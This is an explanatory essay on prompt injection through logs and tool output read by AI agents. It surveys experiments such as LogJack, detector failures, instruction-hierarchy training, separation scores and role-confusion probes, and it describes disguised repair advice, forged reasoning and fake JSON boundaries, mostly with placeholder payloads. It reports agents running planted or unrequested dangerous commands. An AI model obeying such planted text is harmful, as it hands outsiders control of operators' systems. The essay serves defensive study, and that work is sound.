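An attacker who expects a model to read a log can write an instruction into it. The false error report in Agentjacking contained an instruction for a coding agent to run a particular command. Cefalu originally called prompt injection "command injection", which was already the name of an older attack on ordinary software. An agent with access to a shell, the program that runs typed commands, can be vulnerable to both attacks at once.

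### Two meanings of "command injection"

In the classical attack, a program builds a shell command partly from outside text. Suppose that a website displays any file a visitor names by running this command:

```
show-file [name the visitor typed]
```

In many shells, a semicolon separates commands. If the visitor types a file name, a semicolon and a second command, the shell runs both commands, even though the programmer expected only a file name. MITRE's *CWE-77*, the entry for this weakness in the public list that also covers log forging, recommends avoiding the shell where possible and otherwise accepting only input that fits a strict pattern.

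In prompt injection, the attacker writes a command for the model to follow. The command needs no special characters and may never reach a shell, since *[instruction to mark the alert as harmless]* only has to change the model's verdict. MITRE's *CWE-1427* still classifies prompt injection as a kind of command injection. Its first example is a program that inserts two weakness ID numbers into a prompt, and it suggests rejecting any input that isn't such a number. That fix doesn't work for a model that reads logs, because the model has to accept free text, and no set of characters distinguishes a command in English from a description.

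The two meanings join when an agent passes what it has read to a shell:

1. An outsider causes an error, and the log entry repeats the outsider's text, which includes *[advice to run COMMAND]*.
2. A developer asks an agent why the service is failing, and the agent reads the log.
3. The model writes a tool request that contains COMMAND.
4. The application hands COMMAND to the shell, which runs it with the agent's permissions.

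The shell receives a complete, well-formed command from a program that is allowed to send it commands, so a check for stray semicolons finds nothing wrong. MITRE notes that people also call cases like this "command injection", but that a function that lets a user specify a whole command may have an authorisation problem instead. The second description fits the agent better, because its owner has in effect let anyone who can cause an error propose commands, and relies on the model to select which ones to run.

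A command can sometimes run without the model requesting it. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page of Luxembourg's public vulnerability database, includes a November 2026 record for Kiro Web, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) coding product. The record is labelled as both prompt injection and classical command injection. Kiro Web did not properly neutralise markup, so with certain models, an outsider could run commands in a customer's hosted workspace if the agent merely repeated crafted content back to the user. AWS has fixed the fault.

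### Blunt orders and repair advice

Orders to a model can be blunt or can look like routine advice:

```
Blunt:      ERROR payments: [order to disregard earlier
            instructions and run COMMAND]
Disguised:  ERROR payments: permission denied. [statement that
            the standard repair is COMMAND]
```

Blunt orders openly conflict with the model's task, and developers have trained models and detectors on many examples of such orders. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) reports that they were ineffective in one security operations center (SOC) test.

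The disguised order fits the agent's task. A debugging agent has to find out why something failed and repair it, and engineers record how to do this in operational records. Error messages name the missing permission, incident reports list the steps that worked, and runbooks, which are written procedures for known faults, give exact commands. An agent that ignored all such advice would be safe from this attack but of little use for repairs. To refuse only the attacker's advice, the agent has to know who wrote it, and the log entry usually doesn't show that.

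Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, compared the two styles in network operations. They gave three small open models a legitimate task and one record, such as a ticket or a log excerpt, and noted which tool the model chose. When the record contained an open command to ignore policy, the models chose an unsafe action in 67.5% of trials. When it contained a made-up approval, emergency or runbook update, they did so in 97.5%. A safety instruction in the prompt cut these rates to 13.5% and 37.8%, a proportionally larger drop for the open commands. Many of the plausible records also claimed somebody's authority, so the comparison can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of looking routine.

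An injected instruction can blend into a file even when it is worded as a blunt command. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in READMEs, the setup notes that come with software, telling the agent to leak private files. They then had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 follow the notes. Direct commands worked best, while the agent tended to treat suggestions as optional and skip them. When the instruction was in the README itself, the agent copied a private file to another machine by shell command in six of seven trials, but emailed one in only one of seven. Kao and colleagues suspect that agents treat email as riskier. It may also matter that setup notes are full of shell commands and seldom tell anyone to send an email. Fifteen people who reviewed such files for clarity also missed the planted instructions, though nobody had told them to look for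 an attack.

### The LogJack experiment

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested commands of both styles in cloud logs. Harsh Shah, an Amazon employee who did the work independently, wrote 42 records and stored them as real AWS resources, surrounded by realistic content.

| Type of record | Attacks | Attacks seeking remote code execution | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application logs (CloudWatch) | 10 | 3 | 4 |
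| Error reports (SSM) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Output of automated software builds | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Records of account activity (CloudTrail) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logs of small on-demand programs (Lambda) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Remote code execution means that an outsider gets a machine to run code they chose. The other 26 attacks tried to widen an account's permissions, copy data out, change settings or create resources. Shah labelled each attack obvious, disguised (for example, with an invented runbook number) or obfuscated (with the command split across lines or buried in structured data).

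Each of eight models acted as a cloud debugging agent with three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The test software intercepted the commands instead of running them and ended the conversation at the first dangerous one. Each model was tested with three prompts. The "active" prompt told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that the model should report its findings and not execute any fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt told it to execute a fix as soon as it found one. Each model faced 32 attacks five times each under every prompt, which made 160 trials per prompt.

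The main measure is verbatim execution, where the model's first dangerous command exactly matches the planted one. These are the results with the active prompt:

| Model | Ran the planted command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command, attack records | Ran any dangerous command, harmless records | Flagged the attack (of 160 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0 |
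| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 15 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 14 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 115 |

Verbatim execution is a strict measure that leaves out any command the model altered. Devstral copied the planted command in about one trial in six but ran something dangerous in more than half. Sonnet never copied one, yet it ran dangerous commands in 31 trials and in none of its 50 trials on harmless records. Shah attributes these to investigation and repair steps that the model devised itself under the influence of the log. The planted text therefore affected Sonnet too, although the attacker did not get the command they had written. (A false diagnosis can have a similar effect without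 containing any command.)

Disguising an injected command can make a model much more likely to run it. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials, but when a log entry attributed a command to a made-up standard procedure, it ran the command five times out of five. Devstral also ran this type of command in all five trials, explaining that "the resolution is documented in the logs", which would be a good reason only if an engineer had documented it.

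The passive prompt reduced verbatim execution to 1.9% for Gemini, to one trial each for Opus and Qwen, and to zero for four other models. Llama still ran the planted command in 30.0% of trials. One sentence in the prompt was an effective safeguard for most of these models, but it also meant the agent no longer repaired anything. Llama's result shows why an operator who wants a read-only agent should remove its tools for making changes as well as tell it not to use them.

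Six of the eight models ran code-execution attacks with the active prompt. Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 trials, while the two Claude models never did under any prompt. Encouragement to act raised the count for five of the six, but Llama's fell from 29 to 19. Shah does not explain the drop.

### Why detectors missed the planted text

Shah also passed the records to four commercial and open-source detectors. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, the one with an explicit override heading. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one, and wrongly flagged one harmless record. Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail doesn't inspect tool results, so it has no score.

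According to Shah, the detectors recognised the same texts once he removed the log formatting. He calls the effect contextual camouflage, meaning that timestamps, service names and error output make a planted command look like ordinary operations. This is plausible, but the surrounding log also makes the input longer. The study doesn't vary length and format separately, and it gives no figures for the texts in isolation. The cause matters in practice because scanning a log in small pieces should help if length is the problem.

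Other tests suggest that detectors rely heavily on commanding language. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' long-term memory, ChatGPT flagged 85% of planted texts worded as commands but only 6% of those worded as descriptions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's detectors on professional-sounding emails that differed only in whether one clause asserted authority. The detectors gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless email 43% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

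Detectors can catch more than they did in LogJack if the operator tolerates false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that detectors at their default settings caught many injected tool outputs but also flagged a fifth of the benign ones. At that rate, an agent that reads fifty benign log extracts during an investigation would face about ten false alarms.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

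A model notices an attack when it flags the planted text as suspicious, and resists when it does not do what the text asks. Shah concludes that these are separate abilities, partly because Sonnet flagged attacks in 115 trials yet ran dangerous commands in 31. Those totals don't prove that the abilities are separate, because they add up to 146, fewer than the 160 trials, so Sonnet may have run dangerous commands only in trials where it did not flag the attack. The same is true of Opus, which flagged attacks in 128 trials and ran dangerous commands in 25.

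Better evidence comes from a case in which Gemini recognised a planted command as suspicious but still ran part of it. Gemini removed the address the command would have sent data to, treated that as the whole attack, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

The table also shows that models often resisted attacks without flagging them. Qwen flagged 14 attacks and ran dangerous commands in 66 trials, so it did neither in at least 80 trials, half the total. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes "principled rejection", where the agent recognises the instruction as illegitimate and declines it, from "incidental bypass", where the instruction doesn't fit what the agent is doing. An agent protected only by incidental bypass has no protection against repair advice, which is designed to fit a debugging task.

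*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar gap inside models, where information about an attack is present well before it governs the answer. The study covered five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which process text through a stack of layers. In the main test model, a simple classifier could tell attacks from harmless requests by the activity in any layer, including the earliest. Wen and colleagues then replaced the activity in one layer with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. This changed almost nothing in early layers, but in late layers it turned obedience into refusal in 77–92% of cases. Most of these attacks came in the user's own message, however. When the orders were in retrieved documents, which are closer to logs, the replacement worked no better than random activity of the same strength in a test of 600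 items.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they act, and those steps can change the outcome. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' work up to the moment when they read a planted instruction, then let them continue several times from that point. Without reasoning, a small Qwen3 agent nearly always did the same thing on each repeat. Differences between situations accounted for 91% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between repeats of the same situation accounted for the rest. With reasoning, the share between situations fell to 62%, so the agent settled more of the decision after reading the instruction. Reasoning made Qwen3 obey less often but made two other models obey more often, so it is not a dependable safeguard.

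### Harmless records and dangerous commands

The ten control records in LogJack contain realistic errors but no attack. Some describe resolved incidents and include the commands that fixed them. Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of its 50 control trials and Opus in 9, although no one had asked them to rerun earlier fixes.

When a log or tool result reports a command, the command is information about what somebody did, though its grammar may not show this. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related problem with the files in which developers leave guidance for coding agents. A line that tells the agent to use a certain function for progress messages is phrased as a command, but it records how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. After the code changes, the line still reads as an order even though the description is now false.

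The controls raise the question of whether an agent that runs every command it reads is a victim of prompt injection or merely unsafe, since an attacker who plants a command has hardly deceived it. It can be both. An agent that follows commands from any record is unsafe even if nobody attacks it, and prompt injection occurs when an outsider exploits that behavior. The same agent can rerun an old repair by accident and later run a command that an attacker planted.

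Shah calls the tendency to treat records as instructions "orthogonal to injection resistance", and the results partly support this. Gemini almost never ran a dangerous command when given a harmless record, but did so on 88.1% of the attack records. Opus ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on attack records. The similar totals don't mean that the attacks had no effect on Opus, because it ran the planted command in 14 of its 25 dangerous trials on attack records. With the passive prompt, Llama stopped running dangerous commands on harmless records but still ran the planted ones in 30% of trials, so a general tendency to treat records as instructions doesn't fully explain its weakness to injection.

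LogJack's controls don't include genuine repair advice that nobody has yet carried out, so they can't show whether Gemini would distinguish an engineer's advice from an attacker's. Shayoni and colleagues come closer to testing this, with ten scenarios in which a configuration change had real approval. Without a safety instruction, their models applied the approved changes every time and took unsafe actions in 97.5% of the plausible attacks, so they hardly distinguished real approval from invented approval. An agent can't detect a good enough imitation from the text alone, so the proof of approval has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write to.

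### How far the LogJack results reach

Shah wrote all the records by hand and assigned the difficulty labels by judgement. Commands counted as dangerous if they matched a set of unvalidated text patterns, and the paper does not explain how it identified trials in which a model flagged an attack. The test agents accepted arbitrary shell commands, whereas many commercial agents have narrower tools. The study tested no production agents. It ran on two days in April 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

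The published confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat 160 trials as independent when they are five repeats of 32 records. If *V* is the share of variance that lies between records, the 160 trials carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

160 / (1 + 4*V*)

Jia and colleagues measured *V* at 0.91 and 0.62 in a different setting. Those values give a result of about 34 or 46, which would raise the upper limit on Sonnet's true rate from the published 2.3% to roughly 8–10%. The gap between Llama and Sonnet would still be clear after this correction, but the order of the models in the middle of the table may change.

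No published study appears to have rerun LogJack on newer models, and the nearest work is two papers from July 2026. Shayoni and colleagues confirm that plausible injected text succeeds more often than blunt text, though they tested only small models and ran each scenario once. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88.2% on three production models. Its attacks aimed to mislead or hijack the model's output, for example by producing a summary that conceals an intrusion, rather than to get a command executed, so its rates do not replicate Shah's.

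Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in LogJack, but SC Media names it as the model in Tenet's Ghostjacking tests, where the attack usually succeeded. Both results can be right because Tenet used a different agent with different tools and counted a different outcome. An attacker can also revise a text until it works, whereas Shah gave every model the same fixed records. When Tenet had one AI session attack another, each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, according to SecurityWeek.

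## Text that pretends to come from a trusted speaker

In LogJack, GPT-4o ran a planted command that a log entry attributed to a standard procedure. The attribution supplied an author whom a debugging agent would normally trust. When text in a low-trust role, such as tool output, gains the authority of a more trusted role, the attack is called role hijacking. It has three main forms:

| Form | Placeholder | The model's mistake |
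|---|---|---|
| Claimed identity | *[statement that an administrator has approved the change]* | It believes a stranger's claim about who is speaking |
| Imitated user request | *[request worded as a user might word it]* | It treats a stranger's request as the user's |
| Imitated reasoning | *[passage in the manner of the model's own notes]* | It treats a stranger's conclusion as its own |

A claimed identity is at least open to doubt, because the claim is visible in the text. Chat templates have no administrator role, so a claim to be an administrator can succeed in two ways. The model may fail to process the text as tool output, or it may identify the source correctly and still accept the claim. Only the first is role hijacking in the strict sense, and the second is closer to accepting a false fact. The invented approvals in Shayoni and colleagues' network tests could have worked in either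 of these ways.

A forged user request contains no claim that the model could check. Forged reasoning is more insidious because, if the model mistakes it for its own notes, the decision appears to have already been made.

The right remedy depends on which mistake the model makes. If it loses track of who is speaking, better training on roles should help. If it identifies the speaker correctly but still believes unknown sources, it needs proof of approval from outside the text. The model's answers alone usually don't reveal which mistake it made, so some researchers have started to examine models' internal activity.

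### The instruction hierarchy

Developers have mainly responded by training models to rank the roles. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed that system messages should outrank user messages and that tool outputs should have the lowest privilege.

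Under this scheme, a model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is "aligned" with the higher-ranked ones. If a user asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, the instruction is aligned, but telling it to become a gardening helper is misaligned. For aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned ones, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked instruction.

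"The Instruction Hierarchy" simplifies the rule for web pages and tool output by treating every instruction there as misaligned, and so to be ignored. An attacker model planted instructions in search results, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer as though the planted text were absent. The rule is safe but crude, because it also rejects useful instructions. In the paper, a link that invites the reader to click for a sports score counts as an aligned instruction. Genuine repair advice in an error message raises the same difficulty.

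The trained model protected its system prompt much better. It also resisted jailbreaks more than 30% better, although its training had included none. The training also made it sometimes refuse harmless requests.

OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting policy as a rule about sets. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*<sub>*i*</sub> be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from the highest. Then

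*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub>, if that intersection contains at least one response;
*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, otherwise.

Under a ranking of roles, the model obeys a lower role whenever it can do so without disobeying a higher one. Suppose that the system message asks a SOC assistant for one-line verdicts, the user asks it to assess an alert, and the log contains an instruction to mark the alert as harmless. A one-line verdict of "harmless" satisfies all three, so the rule, read literally, lets the attacker's instruction through. The rule blocks it only if the user's request also counts as a demand for a verdict based on the evidence, which any analyst would mean but few would write. A ranking settles open conflicts, but a model that reads logs must also not follow instructions found in them.

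The hierarchy also assigns one rank to a whole tool result, although a single log line can mix a programmer's words with a stranger's. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from June 2026, extends the ranking to five levels. More levels would help with logs only if the application separately labelled the field containing the stranger's text.

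### What laboratories have reported

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which reinforces answers that score well. An attacker model repeatedly revised a low-ranked message to attack the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and a short program checked whether the answer still obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

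Guo and colleagues held one class of attack out of training, in which the low-ranked text contains a false system message, and resistance to it improved too. Most of the benchmarks set a user against a system or developer message, so the average is weak evidence about tool output, though scores on a separate test of injected tool outputs did reach the maximum. To discourage the model from learning a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password appears, they also included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure.

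Newer models do better still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.99% robustness when users try to override higher-ranked instructions, and 99.79% when the instructions are in third-party content. The second figure was 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives Sol's failure rates as about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in OpenAI's own tests of both generations, though both rates are now low.

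The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The attacks and safeguards may have differed between the two companies' runs, so the figures are better evidence of each company's progress than of how the two compare.

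*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still calls the boundary between roles brittle, but it bases this on evaluations from 2024 and 2025. The recent gains are large, though they don't show whether a model resists injected text because it keeps track of the speaker or because the text resembles attacks from its training.

### A measure of separation

One way to test whether a model separates instructions from data is to place the same question in each. The model should answer the question when it is part of the instructions, but not when it is part of the material to be processed. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score.

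Let *g* be a model that takes two inputs, instructions and data. Let *s* be a task, *d* some data, and *q* an unrelated test question. The separation score is

sep(*g*) = E[*D*(*g*(*s*, *q* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *q*, *d*))]

where *D* measures how much two distributions of answers differ, and E takes the average over many combinations of task, data and question. A model that simply joined its two inputs into one string would give the same answers in both cases and score zero.

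Nobody can list every possible answer, so Zverev and colleagues check for a single word instead. Each test question has a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear in the output otherwise. In one item, the task is to classify the tone of a product review, and the test question asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", they count the question as answered.

Suppose that a model faces ten such items:

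| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Question in the instructions | The model answers 8 of 10 |
| The same 8 questions in the data | The model answers 6 and leaves 2 unanswered |

Its utility score is 8/10, or 80%, and its separation score is 2/8, or 25%. The other two items don't count toward separation because the model didn't answer them even when it should have.

GPT-4 had similar scores in 2024, with 83.3% utility and 20.8% separation. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, had the best separation, at 73.2%, but answered only 36.7% of the questions in the instructions. Readers should consider both scores, because a model can score well on separation by failing to follow instructions in general.

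Explicit directions on which part to obey raised GPT-4's separation to 95.3%. Although GPT-4 had helped write the test items, which may have given it an advantage, it still answered hundreds of questions it should have ignored. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised the average separation of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would need a change in architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) tests such a change using the same score.

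The initial scores are low partly because Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to answer users. The test questions also aren't disguised as anyone else's words, so the score shows how much location affects behavior when nobody is impersonating a trusted speaker.

### How a role probe isolates the label

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines how a model internally represents who is speaking. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers. A role probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the token belongs to each of the five roles. Ye and colleagues call the user probability "Userness", the tool probability "Toolness" and the reasoning probability "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

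Ordinary conversations would be poor training material for such a probe. User turns have user tags (the markers around a role's text) and also sound like users, so the probe could learn to recognise questions and informal wording instead of the tags.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by sampling 250 passages of ordinary web text and placing each one, unchanged, under each of the five role tags. This produced 1,250 sequences containing about 1.28 million tokens. Because every passage appears equally often in every role, its wording gives no clue to the right answer. They also balanced the position of the text and left out the tag tokens, so the only remaining clue was whatever effect the tags had on the model's representation of the words.

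The probes also identified roles in real conversations, which they had not been trained on. In a short exchange about growing tomatoes, the model's genuine reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's and assistant's words stayed near zero.

### Style against the label

Ye and colleagues then removed all the tags from the tomato conversation. A probe that responded only to tags could not have identified the reasoning, yet the reasoning still averaged 83% CoTness. When they put the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The model evidently represents text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way as text tagged as reasoning.

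A larger test covered 200 conversations and four open models. It placed real users' messages first under user tags and then under tool tags, as if a search or log query had returned them.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
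| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness under tool tags stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it would have been close to zero if the tag alone had determined the result. The tag had some effect, since Toolness rose in every model, but the style of the text had a much larger effect.

The system role differs in that position was the strongest sign of system text in gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the start of a sequence scored close to 100% "Systemness", while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token averaged about 5%. This may help explain why system prompts become less effective as they get longer.

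### From role confusion to obedience

These results matter for security only if the probe scores predict what a model does. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving an agent web pages to summarise, each hiding the same command to send out a file of credentials. They varied only the framing around the command, using 212 versions, some of which stated explicitly that the text came from the user. The probe scored only the words of the command.

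Over 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the band with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the highest. Every trial used the same command, so differences between commands can't explain the gap. Versions framed as coming from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. This suggests that an explicit claim of identity can shift the model's internal role signal, and so may not work only through persuasion.

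Userness doesn't fully account for an injection's success. Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts success from Userness and the declared role together. With the declared role held fixed, each 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. With Userness held fixed, a framing that named the user still had about 2.3 times the odds of one that named the assistant. The declared role should have made no further difference if the measured confusion were the whole mechanism, so the probe may measure the role signal imperfectly, or the declaration may also work in some other way.

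Forged reasoning was more effective. In a similar agent test, a false user request alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. When forged reasoning was added, the success rate rose to 56–70% on every model. Ye and colleagues also tested forged reasoning in chat, on 313 harmful requests. Even the GPT-5 models, which nearly always refused the plain requests, complied 17–52% of the time with it.

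Two variations in the chat tests help to explain why. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the plausibility of the argument hardly mattered. Rewording the forged text to keep the argument but remove the style of the model's reasoning cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The text's CoTness fell from 79%, which was above the 68% average for the model's genuine reasoning, to 29%. Removing only some features of the style gave intermediate values for both.

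This is stronger evidence than the agent trials provide, because the experimenters deliberately changed the style and the outcome changed too, which shows that style has a causal effect on success. It doesn't prove that the effect passes through the signal the probe measures, since rewording a passage may also change other things inside the model.

### Perception or memory

Ye and colleagues consider two ways a model might resist an injected command. It might use role perception, recognising the text as tool output and ignoring any command in it, whatever the wording, or it might rely on memorisation, refusing because the command resembles attacks from its training. The probes indicate that role perception fails, so they argue that the resistance must come from memorisation. They add that human testers have broken models with near-perfect benchmark scores almost every time, as one would expect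 if those models recognised only familiar attacks.

Role perception would protect an agent that reads logs even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while memorising attacks protects it only against wordings the model has learned. Memorisation also makes the model less useful, because one that has learned to distrust requests to upload files will distrust the user's legitimate requests too, unless it can tell who is asking.

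But the two possibilities don't cover everything. An agent may refuse to send credentials to a stranger because of what the action would do, whoever asked for it. In one of the study's own transcripts, the agent notes that uploading secrets is not allowed, and complies only after reading the forged reasoning. A general rule about harmful actions can apply to wordings the model has never seen, which a memory of particular attacks can't do, though Ye and colleagues would probably count such caution as learned pattern-matching. An agent may also ignore an injected command because it is unrelated to the task.

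The results on held-out attacks count against the narrowest version of the memorisation theory, that models learn only a list of attacks. Wallace and colleagues' model resisted jailbreaks without having trained on any, and Guo and colleagues' model improved against a form of impersonation absent from its training. Still, a held-out attack may share vocabulary or structure with the attacks in training, so a model could pass by recognising the similarity.

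A more direct test would keep the text the same, change only its true role, and check whether the model's behavior changes. Zverev and colleagues' score comes close to this test, and GPT-4's 95.3% shows that location can strongly affect behavior. However, the two locations differed in position as well as role, and the prompt also described which part to obey. Ye and colleagues' finding about system prompts is a reason to suspect that position contributed, since a model could score well by prioritizing whatever comes first.

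The evidence therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the one Ye and colleagues reach. In the models they probed, the label only weakly affects the internal role signal, so much of the resistance probably depends on something else, possibly familiar wording, a poor fit with the task or the likely consequences of the action.

### What the probes leave open

The probes covered four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and all 1,000 of the main agent trials used the smallest, gpt-oss-20b. Outsiders can't probe closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because probing requires access to a model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues expected further training to help models detect forged reasoning. A developer's near-perfect test score could mean that its model is better at telling roles apart, that it has learned to recognise many more attacks, or both.

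The probes are also linear. They assign a weight to each number in the model's representation and add up the results, so they work only if each role corresponds to a consistent direction in that space. Ye and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that tags, style and plain declarations all move text in the same direction, and that this movement predicts whether attacks succeed. But they trained their probes on neutral web text. When user-style text sits under tool tags, the model might still represent the true tag in another direction that these probes don't measure. Training a second probe to identify the tag when style and tag conflict would help settle this. Until someone does so, the measurements don't fully support the claim that the boundary "does not exist in latent space".

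The tag probably influences behavior somewhat in any case. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn to trust system and user text more than tool output, partly from deliberate training and partly because their training data consist largely of conversations in which higher roles are obeyed. This account is compatible with role confusion, because a model may give more weight to what it represents as user text and still be wrong about which text that is.

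In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran an outside test on two other open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 attacks per model. One attack, placed in a failed-login record, led Gemma to explain how an intruder could use the details. They adapted the role probes to measure Systemness, then measured how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

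| Score | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemness (role probe) | 82% | 63% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention to the untrusted text | 95% | 69% | 89% | 64% |
| Presence of an injection (PIShield) | 64% | 90% | 82% | 98% |

The role probe separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than it separated failed ones, as the role confusion theory predicts. The way Gupta and Tembey obtained more successes could have produced this result artificially. They replaced some failed attacks with versions that presented the instruction as authoritative, and kept only the replacements that worked. These made up 41% of the successes on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. The gap between successful and failed attacks was larger on Qwen, so the replacements probably don't explain the result.

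Another signal did better than the role probe. It measured how far the model's attention had shifted from the original task to the untrusted text just before the answer. Successful attacks may therefore depend more on how the model uses a passage than on which speaker it assigns the passage to. Role confusion could be one of several causes of the shift in attention.

PIShield, a detector trained to recognise whether an injection is present, showed the opposite pattern. It was best at spotting attacks that failed, perhaps because an obvious attack is easy both to detect and to refuse. However, an agent can recognise an injection without refusing it. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns from a small Qwen3 agent in which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the agent explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action.

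Neither Ye and colleagues nor Gupta and Tembey altered the role signal. A decisive experiment would lower the Userness of an injected command inside the model, without changing its text, and count how often the agent still obeys. Wen and colleagues' work on late layers shows that such interventions are possible, but that work did not target role.

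## Fake section markers and forged message boundaries

An application that gives a log to a model has to show where its own instructions end and the log begins. Developers mark this boundary with whatever is convenient, such as a pair of tags, quotation marks, brackets, a "Log entries" heading, or a JSON object with separate fields for the task and the data. Anyone who can write into the log can copy these markers, so that the text after a false boundary seems to come from the application or the user. The false error report in Agentjacking used a simple version of this technique by imitating Sentry's advice on resolving an error.

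### One record, two readers

JSON, a common format for logs, gives each field a name and puts its text in quotation marks. If the text itself contains a quotation mark, the program that writes the record puts a backslash in front of it, to show that the field has not ended. Programmers call this escaping. Suppose that a visitor has sent a false end of record as the name of their browser, and that the server has escaped it correctly:

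```
{"event":  "rejected login",
 "client": "ExampleBrowser\" [false end of record] [instruction]",
 "source": "203.0.113.24"}
```

A strict parser reads the record one character at a time and tracks whether it is inside a quoted string, while a model receives the whole record as tokens and infers the structure from everything in its context.

| Part of the record | Strict parser | Language model |
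|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark after the backslash | One more character of the browser's name | Perhaps the end of the name, though the backslash suggests otherwise |
| *[false end of record]* | More of the name | Perhaps the end of the log |
| *[instruction]* | More of the name | Perhaps a request from the application or the user |
| Next quotation mark, with no backslash | End of the name | Another likely boundary |

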